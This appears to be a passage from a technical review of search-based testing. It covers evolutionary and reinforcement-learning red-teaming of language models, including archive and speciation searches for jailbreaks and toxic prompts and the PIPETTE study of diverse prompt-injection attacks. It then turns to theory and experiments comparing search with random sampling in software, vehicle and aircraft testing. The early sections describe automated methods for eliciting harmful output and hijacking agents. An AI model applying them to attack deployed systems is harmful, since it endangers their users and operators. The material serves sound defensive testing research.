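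The descriptors in this study were strategy, encoding and category of request. A program can set these directly, and Mouret and Clune consider MAP-Elites unnecessary in that case. One of the three searches stored no attacks in one category, although a program could have filled those cells by choosing any request from that category. The searches also differed in where they found the models weak, and enumerating the cells would have removed this variation. Copyright attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded in 69.4% of cells in one search and 2.8% in each of the other two.

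The choice of judge matters too. Of 46 answers that the first judge had called harmful, a larger model agreed on 34. Mitra revised the paper in November 2026 because the first version had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. That gave success rates of 34% to 69%, two to three times the corrected ones. The revision also changed the conclusion about reusing attacks. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other generations, up to 52% of the attacks avoided a refusal, but only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers.

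### Species instead of cells

Speciation groups similar candidates during the search, so nobody has to define a grid in advance. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, January 2026) used it to look for prompts that make Llama 3.1 8B write toxic text. The best prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the nearest leader's species if the two are similar enough. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool and may later start its own species. A species can hold at most 25 prompts, which stops one successful species from taking over. If a species stops improving, the program no longer chooses parents from it.

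In five runs of 50 generations, the highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median score of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without, and the prompts found with species covered more topics. The 95th percentile was almost the same (0.30 with species and 0.31 without), so the gain in toxicity was confined to the extreme scores, which are also the ones that luck inflates most. The paper fixes the number of generations but doesn't report whether both searches used the same number of evaluations.

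The follow-up, Shelar and Desell's *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in November and had a better design. Every search used 2,000 evaluations and started from the same 50 prompts, and each version ran ten times. The goal was now to elicit advice on illegal acts, as scored by OpenAI's moderation tool.

The researchers tried two measures of similarity. One compares the meanings of two prompts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. The other asks a language model whether each prompt implies the other. They used each measure to group prompts into species in two ways, either by comparing prompts with a leader, as before, or by linking them in chains. With chains, prompts A and C can join the same species because both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other.

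| Version | Average score of the 50 best prompts (median run) | Species at the end (median run) |
|---|---|---|
| No species | 0.60 | none |
| Embeddings, leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, chains | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, chains | 0.80 | 2 |

All four versions with species had higher medians than the ordinary search, but the results varied widely between runs. The 95% interval for the advantage of chains over leaders is −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. Both intervals include zero, so Shelar and Desell don't rank the two.

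Even with speciation, the best prompts became more alike during the search in every version. The number of species was also a poor guide to the score, since the implication version, with two species, scored as high as the embedding version, with 55. But the two versions found very different prompts. Above a score of 0.9, the embedding version had 21 species on 20 topics, while the implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts on seven topics, 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt.

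Speciation removes the need to choose descriptors, but it requires a measure of similarity, and a bad measure can do as much damage as bad descriptors. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, chains based on implication put 81% of the grouped prompts in species dominated by another topic, compared with 2% for embeddings.

### The same attack thousands of times

Programmers can easily detect duplicates in the shop's checkout by fixing one fault and rerunning every stored sequence. The sequences that no longer lose the shop money depended on that fault. A language model has no single line of code to fix, so a tester needs another way to tell whether two attacks exploit the same weakness.

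Zorz (2026) reports on research into this problem in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, on the security news site Help Net Security. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that diverts the agent from its user's task. The research paper, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studies two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure towards duplicates, because a program rewarded for every success can keep reusing the first trick that works.

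Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Rainbow Teaming's filter also compares wording, so it can reject near-copies but not the same trick in new words.

He and colleagues instead compare how attacks work. For each successful attack, a language model writes a short explanation of how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task. The program turns the explanations into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looks for a small dictionary D of basic techniques that can reproduce them. It minimises

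½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁,

where Γ records how much of each technique each explanation uses. The first term measures the error in reproducing the explanations. The second penalises explanations that use many techniques at once, and α sets the size of that penalty.

To check a new attack, the program finds the techniques in the dictionary that best match it. A language model then rates how completely those techniques explain the attack, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This Explainability Score is near 1 for a known technique in new words and near 0 for a new technique.

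The researchers applied the score to a set of attacks that neither program had seen. A collection that keeps gaining new techniques should explain these attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving, or got slightly worse, after the first 50 of its 250 training steps.

He and colleagues then built their own attack program, which earns an extra reward of

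success × (1 − Explainability Score),

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that scores 0.9 earns 0.1, one that scores 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing. The program regularly adds new techniques to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so it can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier trick. Its collections scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen attacks.

To see which collection was most useful for defence, the researchers trained both models on each one, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of recorded good behaviour. They then tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

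| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models (7,132 against 4,282 on Qwen3-4B) but led to a weaker defence in three of the four settings. Only one of those three differences is large; the other two are one task and two tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates overstate the risk on ordinary tasks.

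PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the strongest defence every time, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Variety is the most likely explanation for the difference, but He and colleagues don't claim that it is the only one, since the collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled them. They also haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.

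One of the attacks in these tests was a genetic search with a MAP-Elites archive. Against three models without the new defence, it hijacked 17.5%, 70% and 92.5% of the tasks. A tree search with almost the same number of attempts hijacked 7.5%, 40% and 50%. The tree search discards weak branches early, while the archive keeps weak candidates if they are the best of their kind. An archive may therefore help even when the tester needs only one success per task, although the two searches differ in other ways.

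## When search should beat random sampling in theory

Every search described so far has a simple rival, which is to draw candidates at random until the budget runs out. If a share p of the attack space causes failure, random sampling needs 1/p evaluations on average to find one. The chance that n draws all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one candidate in a million fails (p = 10⁻⁶), 100,000 random draws have a 90% chance of finding no failures. A million draws, the average number needed to find the first failure, still find none 37% of the time. A tester needs about three million draws to reduce that chance to 5%.

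For random sampling, these numbers depend only on p, not on the damage score or how the program stores candidates. Evolutionary search depends on both the score and the storage method, so it can do far better or far worse than random sampling.

### One attack, three scores

Suppose the shop's checkout page has 20 discount boxes that a customer can tick in any combination. Exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations makes the shop lose money. Random sampling needs 1,048,576 test orders on average to find it, regardless of how the owner scores them.

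The simplest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child. It copies the parent, flips each of the 20 choices with probability 1/20, and keeps the child unless it scores lower than the parent. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) shows how to calculate its expected running time.

**A helpful score** counts the correct choices. If the parent has w wrong choices, the child improves whenever one of those flips and the other 19 choices stay as they are. The probability of this is

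w × 1/20 × (19/20)¹⁹, which is at least w / 20e,

because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ is never less than 1/e. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most 20e/w evaluations. The score never falls, so the algorithm has to wait at most once for each value of w, from 20 down to 1. Adding the waits gives

20e × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 54.4 × 3.60 ≈ 196.

For n choices, the bound is e·n·Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 40 choices, the bound is about 465 evaluations, while random sampling would need about 1.1 trillion.

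More than a quarter of the 196 evaluations are needed to correct the last wrong choice. The bound is slightly pessimistic because a random start has ten correct choices on average, and starting with ten correct lowers the bound to about 159. Since 36% of mutations change nothing, the program can skip those evaluations if the checkout always gives the same answer to the same input.

**A pass/fail score** is 1 for the losing combination and 0 for all the others. With this score, the algorithm accepts every child and wanders at random until it finds the losing combination. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites a proof that this takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ evaluations for n choices, or 1.66 million for 20 choices. This is worse than random sampling because some mutations flip nothing, so the algorithm evaluates the same combination again.

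Accepting ties is essential here. If the algorithm kept the parent whenever the scores were equal, a run that started with ten wrong choices would have to flip exactly those ten at once, which takes about 17 trillion evaluations on average.

**A misleading score** rises as the search moves away from the answer. Suppose the basket sells for £90, each ticked box takes £1 off, and an order with no boxes ticked triggers a bug that charges nothing. The owner's usual score, £60 minus the price, goes up with every tick. The algorithm soon ticks all 20 boxes, and from there it can reach the bug only by unticking all of them in a single mutation. The probability of that is (1/20)²⁰, so the average wait is

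20²⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ evaluations.

At a million test orders a second, this would take more than three trillion years. No score can make the expected wait longer, because the algorithm always has at least this chance of reaching the answer in a single step.

### Restarts and other escapes

Restarting the search from new random points makes this problem much less severe. If each attempt takes at most L evaluations and succeeds with probability at least q, the expected total number of evaluations is at most L/q. Doerr uses this argument to prove running-time bounds. Under the misleading score, each random start has a one in 1,048,576 chance of being the answer, so restarting every 200 evaluations reduces the expected total from 10²⁶ to at most 210 million. A fast program could manage that many, but random sampling would probably still be quicker.

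Restarts are much more useful when a reasonable share of starting points lead to the answer. If one start in ten reaches it within 200 evaluations, the search is expected to take at most 2,000 evaluations in total.

Another remedy is to vary the mutation size. The "fast" version of the algorithm in Doerr usually flips a few choices but occasionally flips each one with probability 1/2, which is the same as drawing a new random candidate. Its expected time is at most proportional to n^β × 2ⁿ, where β > 1 controls how rare large mutations are.

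The easiest protection is to test a fresh random candidate in every second evaluation. The search then needs at most about 2.1 million evaluations on average under any score, twice as many as random sampling alone. Under the helpful score it needs at most 392, twice as many as evolution alone.

Real scores are more likely to be misleading in parts than as a whole. Suppose the 20 choices fall into groups. Within each group, the score is highest when every choice is right, but otherwise rises as more choices become wrong. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) proves that with m such groups of k choices, the one-parent algorithm's expected time grows no faster than (mk)ᵏ × ln m, because it has to flip all k choices in a group at once.

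In the 20-choice example, the number of evaluations rises quickly with group size. Groups of two take about 3,000 evaluations, and groups of four take up to about 830,000, which is only slightly better than random sampling. Groups of five take several million, which is worse than random sampling. If the tester knew which choices belonged to each group, the program could try all 16 settings of each group of four in turn, which would take 80 evaluations for the five groups.

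### The no-free-lunch theorem

A better algorithm would not have helped much with the pass/fail score. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which people sometimes quote as proof that all search methods are equally good. The exact statement is narrower. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, set it out as follows:

- X is a finite attack space, and Y is a finite set of possible scores.
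- The algorithms never evaluate a candidate twice, and they learn about the system only from the scores.
- The measure of performance depends only on the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen, such as the highest score after m evaluations.

Then any two algorithms reach any given level of performance on the same number of functions from X to Y, so all algorithms have the same average performance if every function is equally likely.

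A sharper version of the result covers smaller sets of functions. If all functions in a set have equal weight, the result holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set.

Two yes-or-no choices give four candidates. There are four pass/fail functions with exactly one success, and shuffling the scores of any of them produces one of the four, so the set is closed under shuffling. Whatever order an algorithm tries the candidates in, it finds the success on its first try for one function, on its second for another, and so on, for an average of 2.5 tries. With 20 choices, the average is 524,288.5. No algorithm can beat this if every combination is equally likely to be the answer. The one-parent algorithm does worse because it repeats candidates. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) notes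 that the theorem doesn't cover algorithms that do this.

The helpful score, by contrast, gives one function for each of the 1,048,576 possible answers. If we shuffle the scores of one of these functions, a combination with 19 correct choices might score 0. The result no longer counts correct choices, so it isn't in the set. The set is therefore not closed under shuffling, and the theorem doesn't apply.

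Igel and Toussaint argue that the theorem doesn't apply to most practical problems for a similar reason: in a real system, similar candidates tend to get similar scores. Suppose ticking one more box never changes the price by more than £8, but the lowest and highest prices differ by £60. Some shuffle of the prices would put those two just one box apart, which the shop's rules don't allow. A limit on the number of local optima also rules out some shuffles.

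When the theorem doesn't apply, some algorithm can beat random sampling, but it may not be evolutionary search. The theorem doesn't apply to the misleading score either, and evolutionary search does terribly there. The theorem does rule out a search that beats random sampling without relying on any regularity in the system. If a vendor claims that a search tool works equally well on everything, a tester can ask which regularities it exploits.

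### What researchers have proved about real testing problems

Runtime analysis is the mathematical study of how the expected number of evaluations grows with problem size. Θ(n²) means the number grows in proportion to n², and O(n²) means it grows no faster than that.

In *Runtime analysis of the (1+1) EA on computing unique input output sequences*, Lehre and Yao (2014) studied a problem from the testing of communication protocols. A finite state machine has a fixed number of states, and each input makes it output a symbol and sometimes move to another state. To check that the machine is in a particular state without seeing inside it, a tester needs an input sequence whose output no other starting state would produce. A sequence's score is the number of other states it rules out. Lehre and Yao analysed the one-parent algorithm on three types of machine with n states.

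**Counters** output a signal when they have received a certain symbol n times. Each extra copy of that symbol in the input rules out one more state, so the score is almost the same as the helpful score above. The search's expected time is O(nm log n), where m is the number of input symbols, while random sampling takes exponential time. For a counter with 100 states and two symbols, the curve Lehre and Yao fitted to their experiments gives about 900 evaluations, while random sampling would need about 10²⁸.

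**Sequence detectors**, like electronic locks, respond only to a particular keyword. For some detectors, all but two input sequences get the same score, so both evolution and random sampling take exponential time.

On **gap machines**, a sequence scores higher the more 1s it starts with, but the answer needs k consecutive 0s near the beginning. The algorithm has to flip all k symbols at once, which takes Θ(nᵏ) expected time. With 50 states, the fitted curves give about 6,300 evaluations for k = 2, 215,000 for k = 3 and 10 million for k = 4. Random sampling would be much slower, needing trillions of evaluations for k = 4.

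The machines with k = 2 and k = 4 look very similar, so a tester can't assume that a search that was quick on one system will be quick on a similar one. No method is likely to be fast on every machine, because the general problem is NP-hard.

Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, analysed a standard example from software testing, a short program that reads three whole numbers and decides whether they could be the sides of a triangle and, if so, what type. The search has to find inputs that make the program take each of its 12 branches. The hardest branch to reach is the one for equilateral triangles, which needs three equal positive numbers.

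If each number can take n values, half of them positive, there are n³ possible inputs and n/2 correct ones. Random sampling therefore needs 2n² evaluations on average. The other methods used the branch distance as their score. The last column of the table gives approximate values for n = 8,192 from the curves Arcuri fitted to experiments.

| Method | Expected evaluations | Fitted value at n = 8,192 |
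|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2n² | 154 million |
| Hill climbing in steps of 1 | Θ(n) | 14,000 |
| Alternating variable method | O((log n)²) | 66 |
| One-parent evolutionary algorithm | Θ((log n)⁵) | 51 million |

The alternating variable method changes one number at a time and doubles its step for as long as the score improves. It needs restarts because it can get stuck. From the input (−6, −6, −6), for example, changing any number by 1 makes the score worse, although the three numbers are already equal. Restarting from a new random input soon solves this.

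The evolutionary algorithm's expected time eventually grows more slowly than hill climbing's, but the algorithm was thousands of times slower at the sizes tested. Ignoring constant factors, Arcuri calculates that it would overtake hill climbing when n exceeds about five million. The measurements suggest a much later crossover. The algorithm was probably slow at these sizes partly because it stored numbers in binary, where going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) means flipping four bits at once. A proof about growth is therefore weak evidence of which method is faster on a problem of a given size.

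The same analysis shows that without the branch distance, hill climbing and the alternating variable method both need Θ(n²) evaluations, like random sampling, so their whole advantage came from that score.

Second, random sampling takes a constant number of evaluations on 10 of the 12 branches, however large n is. One of these branches requires only that the first number be greater than the second, which random sampling satisfies in about two tries. Hill climbing takes Θ(n) on that branch, because if the first number starts much too small, it has to climb one step at a time. Arcuri therefore recommends random testing first, then a more sophisticated search for whatever remains.

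*Design and analysis of different alternating variable searches for search-based software testing* (Kempka, McMinn and Sudholt, 2015) extended this work beyond a single program, to any score with a single peak and a search that starts at most d steps away from it. The original alternating variable method takes Θ((log d)²) evaluations in the worst case, while a version that repeatedly narrows the interval containing the peak takes O(log d). On one complex branch with several local optima, the new version reached a local optimum faster but performed worse overall, because it tended to end at less useful ones.

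### When a smarter search costs too much

All these results count evaluations, but a tester pays for time. Suppose one step of the search, including the work of choosing the candidate, takes c times as long as testing a random one. If the search needs E steps on average, it beats random sampling when

c × E < 1/p.

Under the helpful score, E = 196 and 1/p = 1,048,576, so search beats random sampling even if each search step takes 5,000 times as long as a random one. Under the pass/fail score, random sampling is faster even if the steps take the same time.

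Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, made a related argument about testers who want to cover as much of a program's behaviour as possible. They divide the inputs into classes in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing takes one unit of time per test and often tests the same class more than once. An idealised systematic method takes c units per test but never repeats a class.

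With 100 equally large classes and c = 2, random testing has covered about 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, while the systematic method has covered 40%. Both reach about 80% after 160 units. Random testing covers more at first because nearly every test hits a new class, but it slows down as fewer new classes remain.

To cover a share x of the inputs, the systematic method can be faster on average only if c is less than about

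1 / (e·x·(1 − x)).

For 90% coverage, the formula gives a limit of 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41 milliseconds. The formula is an approximate upper limit for all programs, and the real limit is often lower. If the classes are equally large, the limit is 2.6 for 90% coverage and 4.65 for 99%, although the general formula gives 37 for 99%.

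The result changes when classes differ greatly in size and the goal is to find errors. In one set of simulations, a few classes contained nearly all the inputs, and most of the 20 errors were in tiny classes. Random testing found fewer than three of the errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same total time. Red-teamers often face this situation, because ordinary use has already exposed the common failures.

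The comparison doesn't transfer directly to evolutionary search. An evolutionary algorithm often wastes tests on classes it has already covered, which the systematic method never does. But it can also follow a rising score towards a tiny class, while the systematic method picks the next class at random. The argument applies most directly to searches that spend effort on variety without a useful score to guide them.

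Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to the systematic method when the expected wait for a new class exceeds c. With 1,000 equal classes and c = 5, it switches after finding 800 of them. In simulations with four different distributions of class sizes, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. A real tester doesn't know the number of classes, but can estimate the wait from the times between recent discoveries. If an evolutionary search takes over, the most damaging candidates from the random tests can form its first population.

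## Search against random sampling in experiments

Proofs about running time describe idealised problems. To find out whether search is worthwhile on a real system, a tester has to run both search and random sampling on that system and compare them. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison.

### A fair comparison

For a fair comparison, search and random sampling need the same attack space and validity rules. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, compared their traffic scenario generator with an earlier one that started every car at rest. Their generator could start cars at any speed, which might have explained its better results. They repeated the experiments with all cars at rest, and their generator still did better.

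Random sampling should also get the same help as the search. Earlier experiments had suggested that EvoSuite, a program that evolves tests for Java code, was far better than the random generator Randoop. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues, in *Random or Genetic Algorithm Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* (2015), attributed most of that gap to engineering. For example, EvoSuite fills its tests with constants it finds in the code, and Randoop doesn't. A comparison of two tools reflects all their differences, so it is better to run both methods inside one tool.

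When evaluations are quick, search and random sampling should get equal time as well as equal numbers of evaluations. In Shamshiri and colleagues' experiments, random generation executed 1.3 times as many program statements as the genetic algorithm in the same time, because the genetic algorithm spent part of its time copying tests. Evaluations used to tune the search's settings should also count toward its budget.

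Because both methods depend on luck, each needs many independent runs. Suppose the shop's owner runs an evolutionary search and random sampling five times each, and records the largest loss that each run finds:

- evolutionary search: £19, £19, £19, £11, £4
- random sampling: £11, £11, £4, £4, £2

A common effect size for such results is Vargha and Delaney's Â₁₂. It takes every pair of one evolutionary run and one random run, and counts 1 if the evolutionary run did better, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The three £19 runs win all 15 of their pairs, the £11 run scores 4 and the £4 run scores 2, so

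Â₁₂ = (15 + 4 + 2) / 25 = 0.84.

A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Cavaleri and colleagues call anything from 0.714 upwards large.

The owner also needs a significance test, usually the Mann–Whitney U test. It gives the probability of a gap at least this wide if the same ten results were assigned to the two methods at random. Here that probability is 12%, so five runs per method are too few even for an effect of this size. If ten runs per method gave results in the same proportions, it would fall to about 1%. With hundreds of runs, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the effect size has to accompany the test.

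The comparison should count distinct failures as well as the worst one, because a method can find the same fault many times. Cavaleri and colleagues therefore sorted collisions into 8 × 11 × 11 = 968 possible kinds by point of impact, relative speed and angle. Two collisions of different kinds may still have the same cause, but the same sorting applies to both methods.

### Java classes

Shamshiri and colleagues added random generation to EvoSuite and compared it with the tool's genetic algorithm on Java classes, the units that make up a Java program. The goal was coverage, the share of a class's branches that the tests reach. The researchers drew 1,000 classes from 110 open-source projects, dropped a few that EvoSuite couldn't handle, and gave each method two minutes per class. Over 50 runs, the genetic algorithm covered 67.84% of branches on average, and random generation covered 67.94%.

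The extended study, *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* (Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues, 2018), doubled the number of runs and added a second evolutionary algorithm, modelled on chemical reactions.

| Method | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 69.10% |
| Chemical reaction optimisation | 68.87% |
| Random, with constants from the code | 68.76% |
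| Random, without them | 65.22% |

Supplying constants from the code raised random generation's coverage by 3.5 percentage points. Switching from random generation with constants to a genetic algorithm added another 0.3 points. The two methods did not differ significantly on 78% of the 975 classes. The genetic algorithm was significantly better on 114 classes and significantly worse on 103, and the average effect size was 0.51.

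Some of these ties are weak evidence about search, because the classes were too easy or too hard for both methods. Each method covered about 400 classes completely. Other classes needed a database or a web service that the experiment didn't provide.

On the rest, the difference depended on gradients. Fewer than a third of the conditions in the code compared numbers, and only those could indicate whether a search was getting closer. Most of the others checked a true-or-false value or whether an object existed. The researchers classed a branch as a gradient branch if any run recorded a distance other than 0 or 1, and as a plateau branch otherwise. The genetic algorithm covered 5,037 gradient branches against 4,548 for random generation, but only 3,508 plateau branches against 3,817. Overall, it covered about 2% more branches.

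Shamshiri and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm fell behind on plateaus because it kept varying the tests it already had, while random generation kept building new ones. The genetic algorithm could also discard useful tests: if one set of tests reached branches A and B and another reached B, C and D, selection favoured the second, and A could drop out of the final result. Random generation stored every test that reached a new branch. When the researchers gave the genetic algorithm the same kind of store, it was significantly better on 163 classes and worse on 75, so part of the original tie came from this difference in which tests were kept. More time helped less, with average coverage after ten minutes without the store at 69.81% for the genetic algorithm and 68.95% for random generation.

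The tie may not extend to other kinds of code. In earlier comparisons on procedural programs, which tend to have larger functions with more inputs, guided search beat random sampling every time. Neither study measured fault finding, for which coverage is only a proxy.

### Control systems

In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues looked for the smallest change in operating conditions that makes a controller break its safety rule. For a cart that balances a pole, the change might be a heavier cart or a stronger push. Small changes matter most because they are the most likely to occur in use.

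In each of three runs, random sampling and CMA-ES each chose 100 settings. For every setting, a separate CMA-ES search then looked for the system's worst behaviour under those conditions, so the random method was random only in its choice of settings.

The table gives results for five of the 12 combinations of system and controller. The failure counts are totals over 300 settings. The last two columns show the smallest change that caused a failure in each run, averaged over runs, on a scale where 0 means normal conditions.

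| System and controller | Failures, random | Failures, CMA-ES | Smallest change, random | Smallest change, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, conventional | 108 | 61 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Lunar lander, learned | 99 | 74 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Car on a circular course, learned | 98 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Cart and pole, conventional | 27 | 17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Cruise control, conventional | 1 | 5 | 0.66 (one run) | 0.66 |

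Random sampling found more failures than CMA-ES in eight of the ten combinations where either method found any. The number of failures found mostly reflects how much of the attack space fails. CMA-ES found fewer because it was searching for small changes. This moved it towards the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, where many of its samples landed on the safe side.

Zhang and colleagues compared the average size of all the failing changes, which favours a method that clusters its samples near the boundary. For an engineer looking for the smallest change, the best result in each run matters more, and CMA-ES's advantage on that measure is often narrower. For a car driving along a walled track, the averages were 0.41 for random sampling and 0.32 for CMA-ES, but the smallest changes were 0.19 and 0.17. On the cart and pole, CMA-ES had almost no advantage, because the score was flat across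 the safe region and dropped abruptly at its edge, which gave the search little guidance.

Cruise control was the only system with a small but reachable failure region. CMA-ES found it in all three runs, while random sampling found it in one of three. The results were the same with a third parameter added. Across both setups, CMA-ES succeeded in six of six runs and random sampling in two of six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.06).

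Three runs per method are too few to support firm conclusions, and the paper reports no significance tests. On a four-parameter version of the cart-pole problem, CMA-ES found no failures in one run, eight in another and 48 in the third, so testers who ran it only once could have reached very different conclusions about it.

The choice of search algorithm can matter as much as the decision to search at all. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built learned controllers for nine industrial systems and attacked both these and the conventional controllers with four algorithms. These were Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of candidates away from its worst member; SOAR, which restarts its search adaptively; CMA-ES; and simulated annealing. Each algorithm had 30 attempts per system, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts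 succeeded on four of the systems.

| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Every algorithm failed in all 30 attempts on at least one system that another algorithm broke. Results from a handful of control systems can't prove a mathematical theorem, although Song and colleagues say these prove the no-free-lunch theorem. They do support dividing the budget between dissimilar algorithms, since CMA-ES and SOAR together broke all four of these systems and neither broke all four alone.

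The benchmark did not give random sampling the same 300 simulations, so it can't show whether any of the four algorithms beat random sampling. The researchers report searching only systems that had passed 100 random simulations. But some of the systems in their results failed on the first simulation in all 30 attempts, so a few hundred random runs would have broken those as well.

### Driving

In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) ran the same number of simulations with each method. Two cars met at a junction in one of six ways, such as one turning left across the other's path. Each candidate was a set of seven numbers, including the cars' speeds, starting distances and braking. The damage score ran from 0 to 22, with 10 points for a collision and up to 12 for near misses, judged by distance and time to impact.

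The genetic algorithm ran for 30 generations of 100 candidates in each scenario, or 18,000 simulations in all. It produced 3,249 collisions, compared with 2,482 from 18,000 random candidates.

| Scenario | All 30 generations, genetic | All 30 generations, random | Last ten, genetic | Last ten, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 673 | 651 | 220 | 204 |
| B | 577 | 355 | 249 | 133 |
| C | 544 | 327 | 273 | 101 |
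| D | 386 | 322 | 158 | 109 |
| E | 377 | 284 | 195 | 82 |
| F | 692 | 543 | 312 | 174 |

The genetic algorithm caused 31% more collisions than random sampling overall, but its lead grew during the search. It caused only 10% more in the first 20 generations and 75% more in the last ten. Stopping after 20 generations would have made the two methods look almost equal.

Part of the genetic algorithm's lead came from producing fewer invalid scenes. About 29% of the random candidates described scenes that the simulator couldn't run, compared with 25% of the genetic algorithm's candidates. Among valid simulations, 23.9% of those from the genetic algorithm ended in a collision, compared with 19.4% of those from random sampling.

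Shimanuki and colleagues found the difference in collisions significant in scenarios B, C and F. However, their 18,000 simulations allow for only one genetic search in each of the six scenarios, at 30 generations of 100 candidates per search. Each generation descends from the one before, so the generations aren't independent repeats, and a significance test on them can't show how a second search would have turned out. The researchers also observed that the genetic algorithm tended to settle on local optima. They didn't sort the collisions by type, so many of the extra ones may be near-copies.

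Random sampling easily found a first failure here, since about one random candidate in seven caused a collision. Failures were rarer in two earlier driving studies that Shimanuki and colleagues list. In both, 3.7% of random candidates caused collisions, while the genetic algorithms reached collision rates of 13.3% in one study and 30.7% in the other.

In July 2026, Cavaleri and colleagues ran experiments with several self-driving cars on the same road, each reacting to the others. Their program, EVITA, evolves the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights. They compared it only with DoppelTest, another genetic algorithm and the only other open-source program they knew of that creates such scenarios. The comparison had equal time limits, ten runs, significance tests and effect sizes, but no random sampling, so it can show which genetic algorithm works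 better but not whether either is worth using over random sampling.

The two programs differ mainly in how they score scenarios. DoppelTest rewards collisions and broken traffic rules directly. EVITA, which doesn't count collisions, rewards scenarios in which cars often change their planned paths because of something around them. It also prefers changes unlike those in earlier scenarios and uses as few cars as possible.

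In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software on a simulated city street, EVITA caused 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest caused 30 of four kinds. EVITA also found significantly more kinds of collision on suburban roads and highways, where the cars used a different driving program. A likely reason is that a car changes its plans many times before it crashes, so EVITA can score some safe scenarios higher than others. Its reward for variety may also have kept it from repeating one kind of collision, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

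### A collision avoidance system for aircraft

ACAS X watches the traffic around an aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The American standards body RTCA accepted it in 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. While the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched prototypes for near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). They received each prototype as a compiled program and couldn't read its internal state.

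Their method, adaptive stress testing, is a form of most-likely failure analysis. The attacker controls the random events in a simulation, here the pilots' own manoeuvres, which follow a statistical model learned from radar records of American airspace. It works as follows:

1. Place two aircraft in fixed starting positions.
2. For each second of flight, choose a random seed. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres and reports how likely they were.
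3. Stop at a near-collision or after 50 steps, and score the whole flight.
4. Use the scores to decide which earlier point to continue from. To return to it, restart the simulation and replay the seeds that led there.

The last step gets around the hidden state, because the same seeds always reproduce the same flight. The score of a flight is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if there is a near-collision,

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if there is not,

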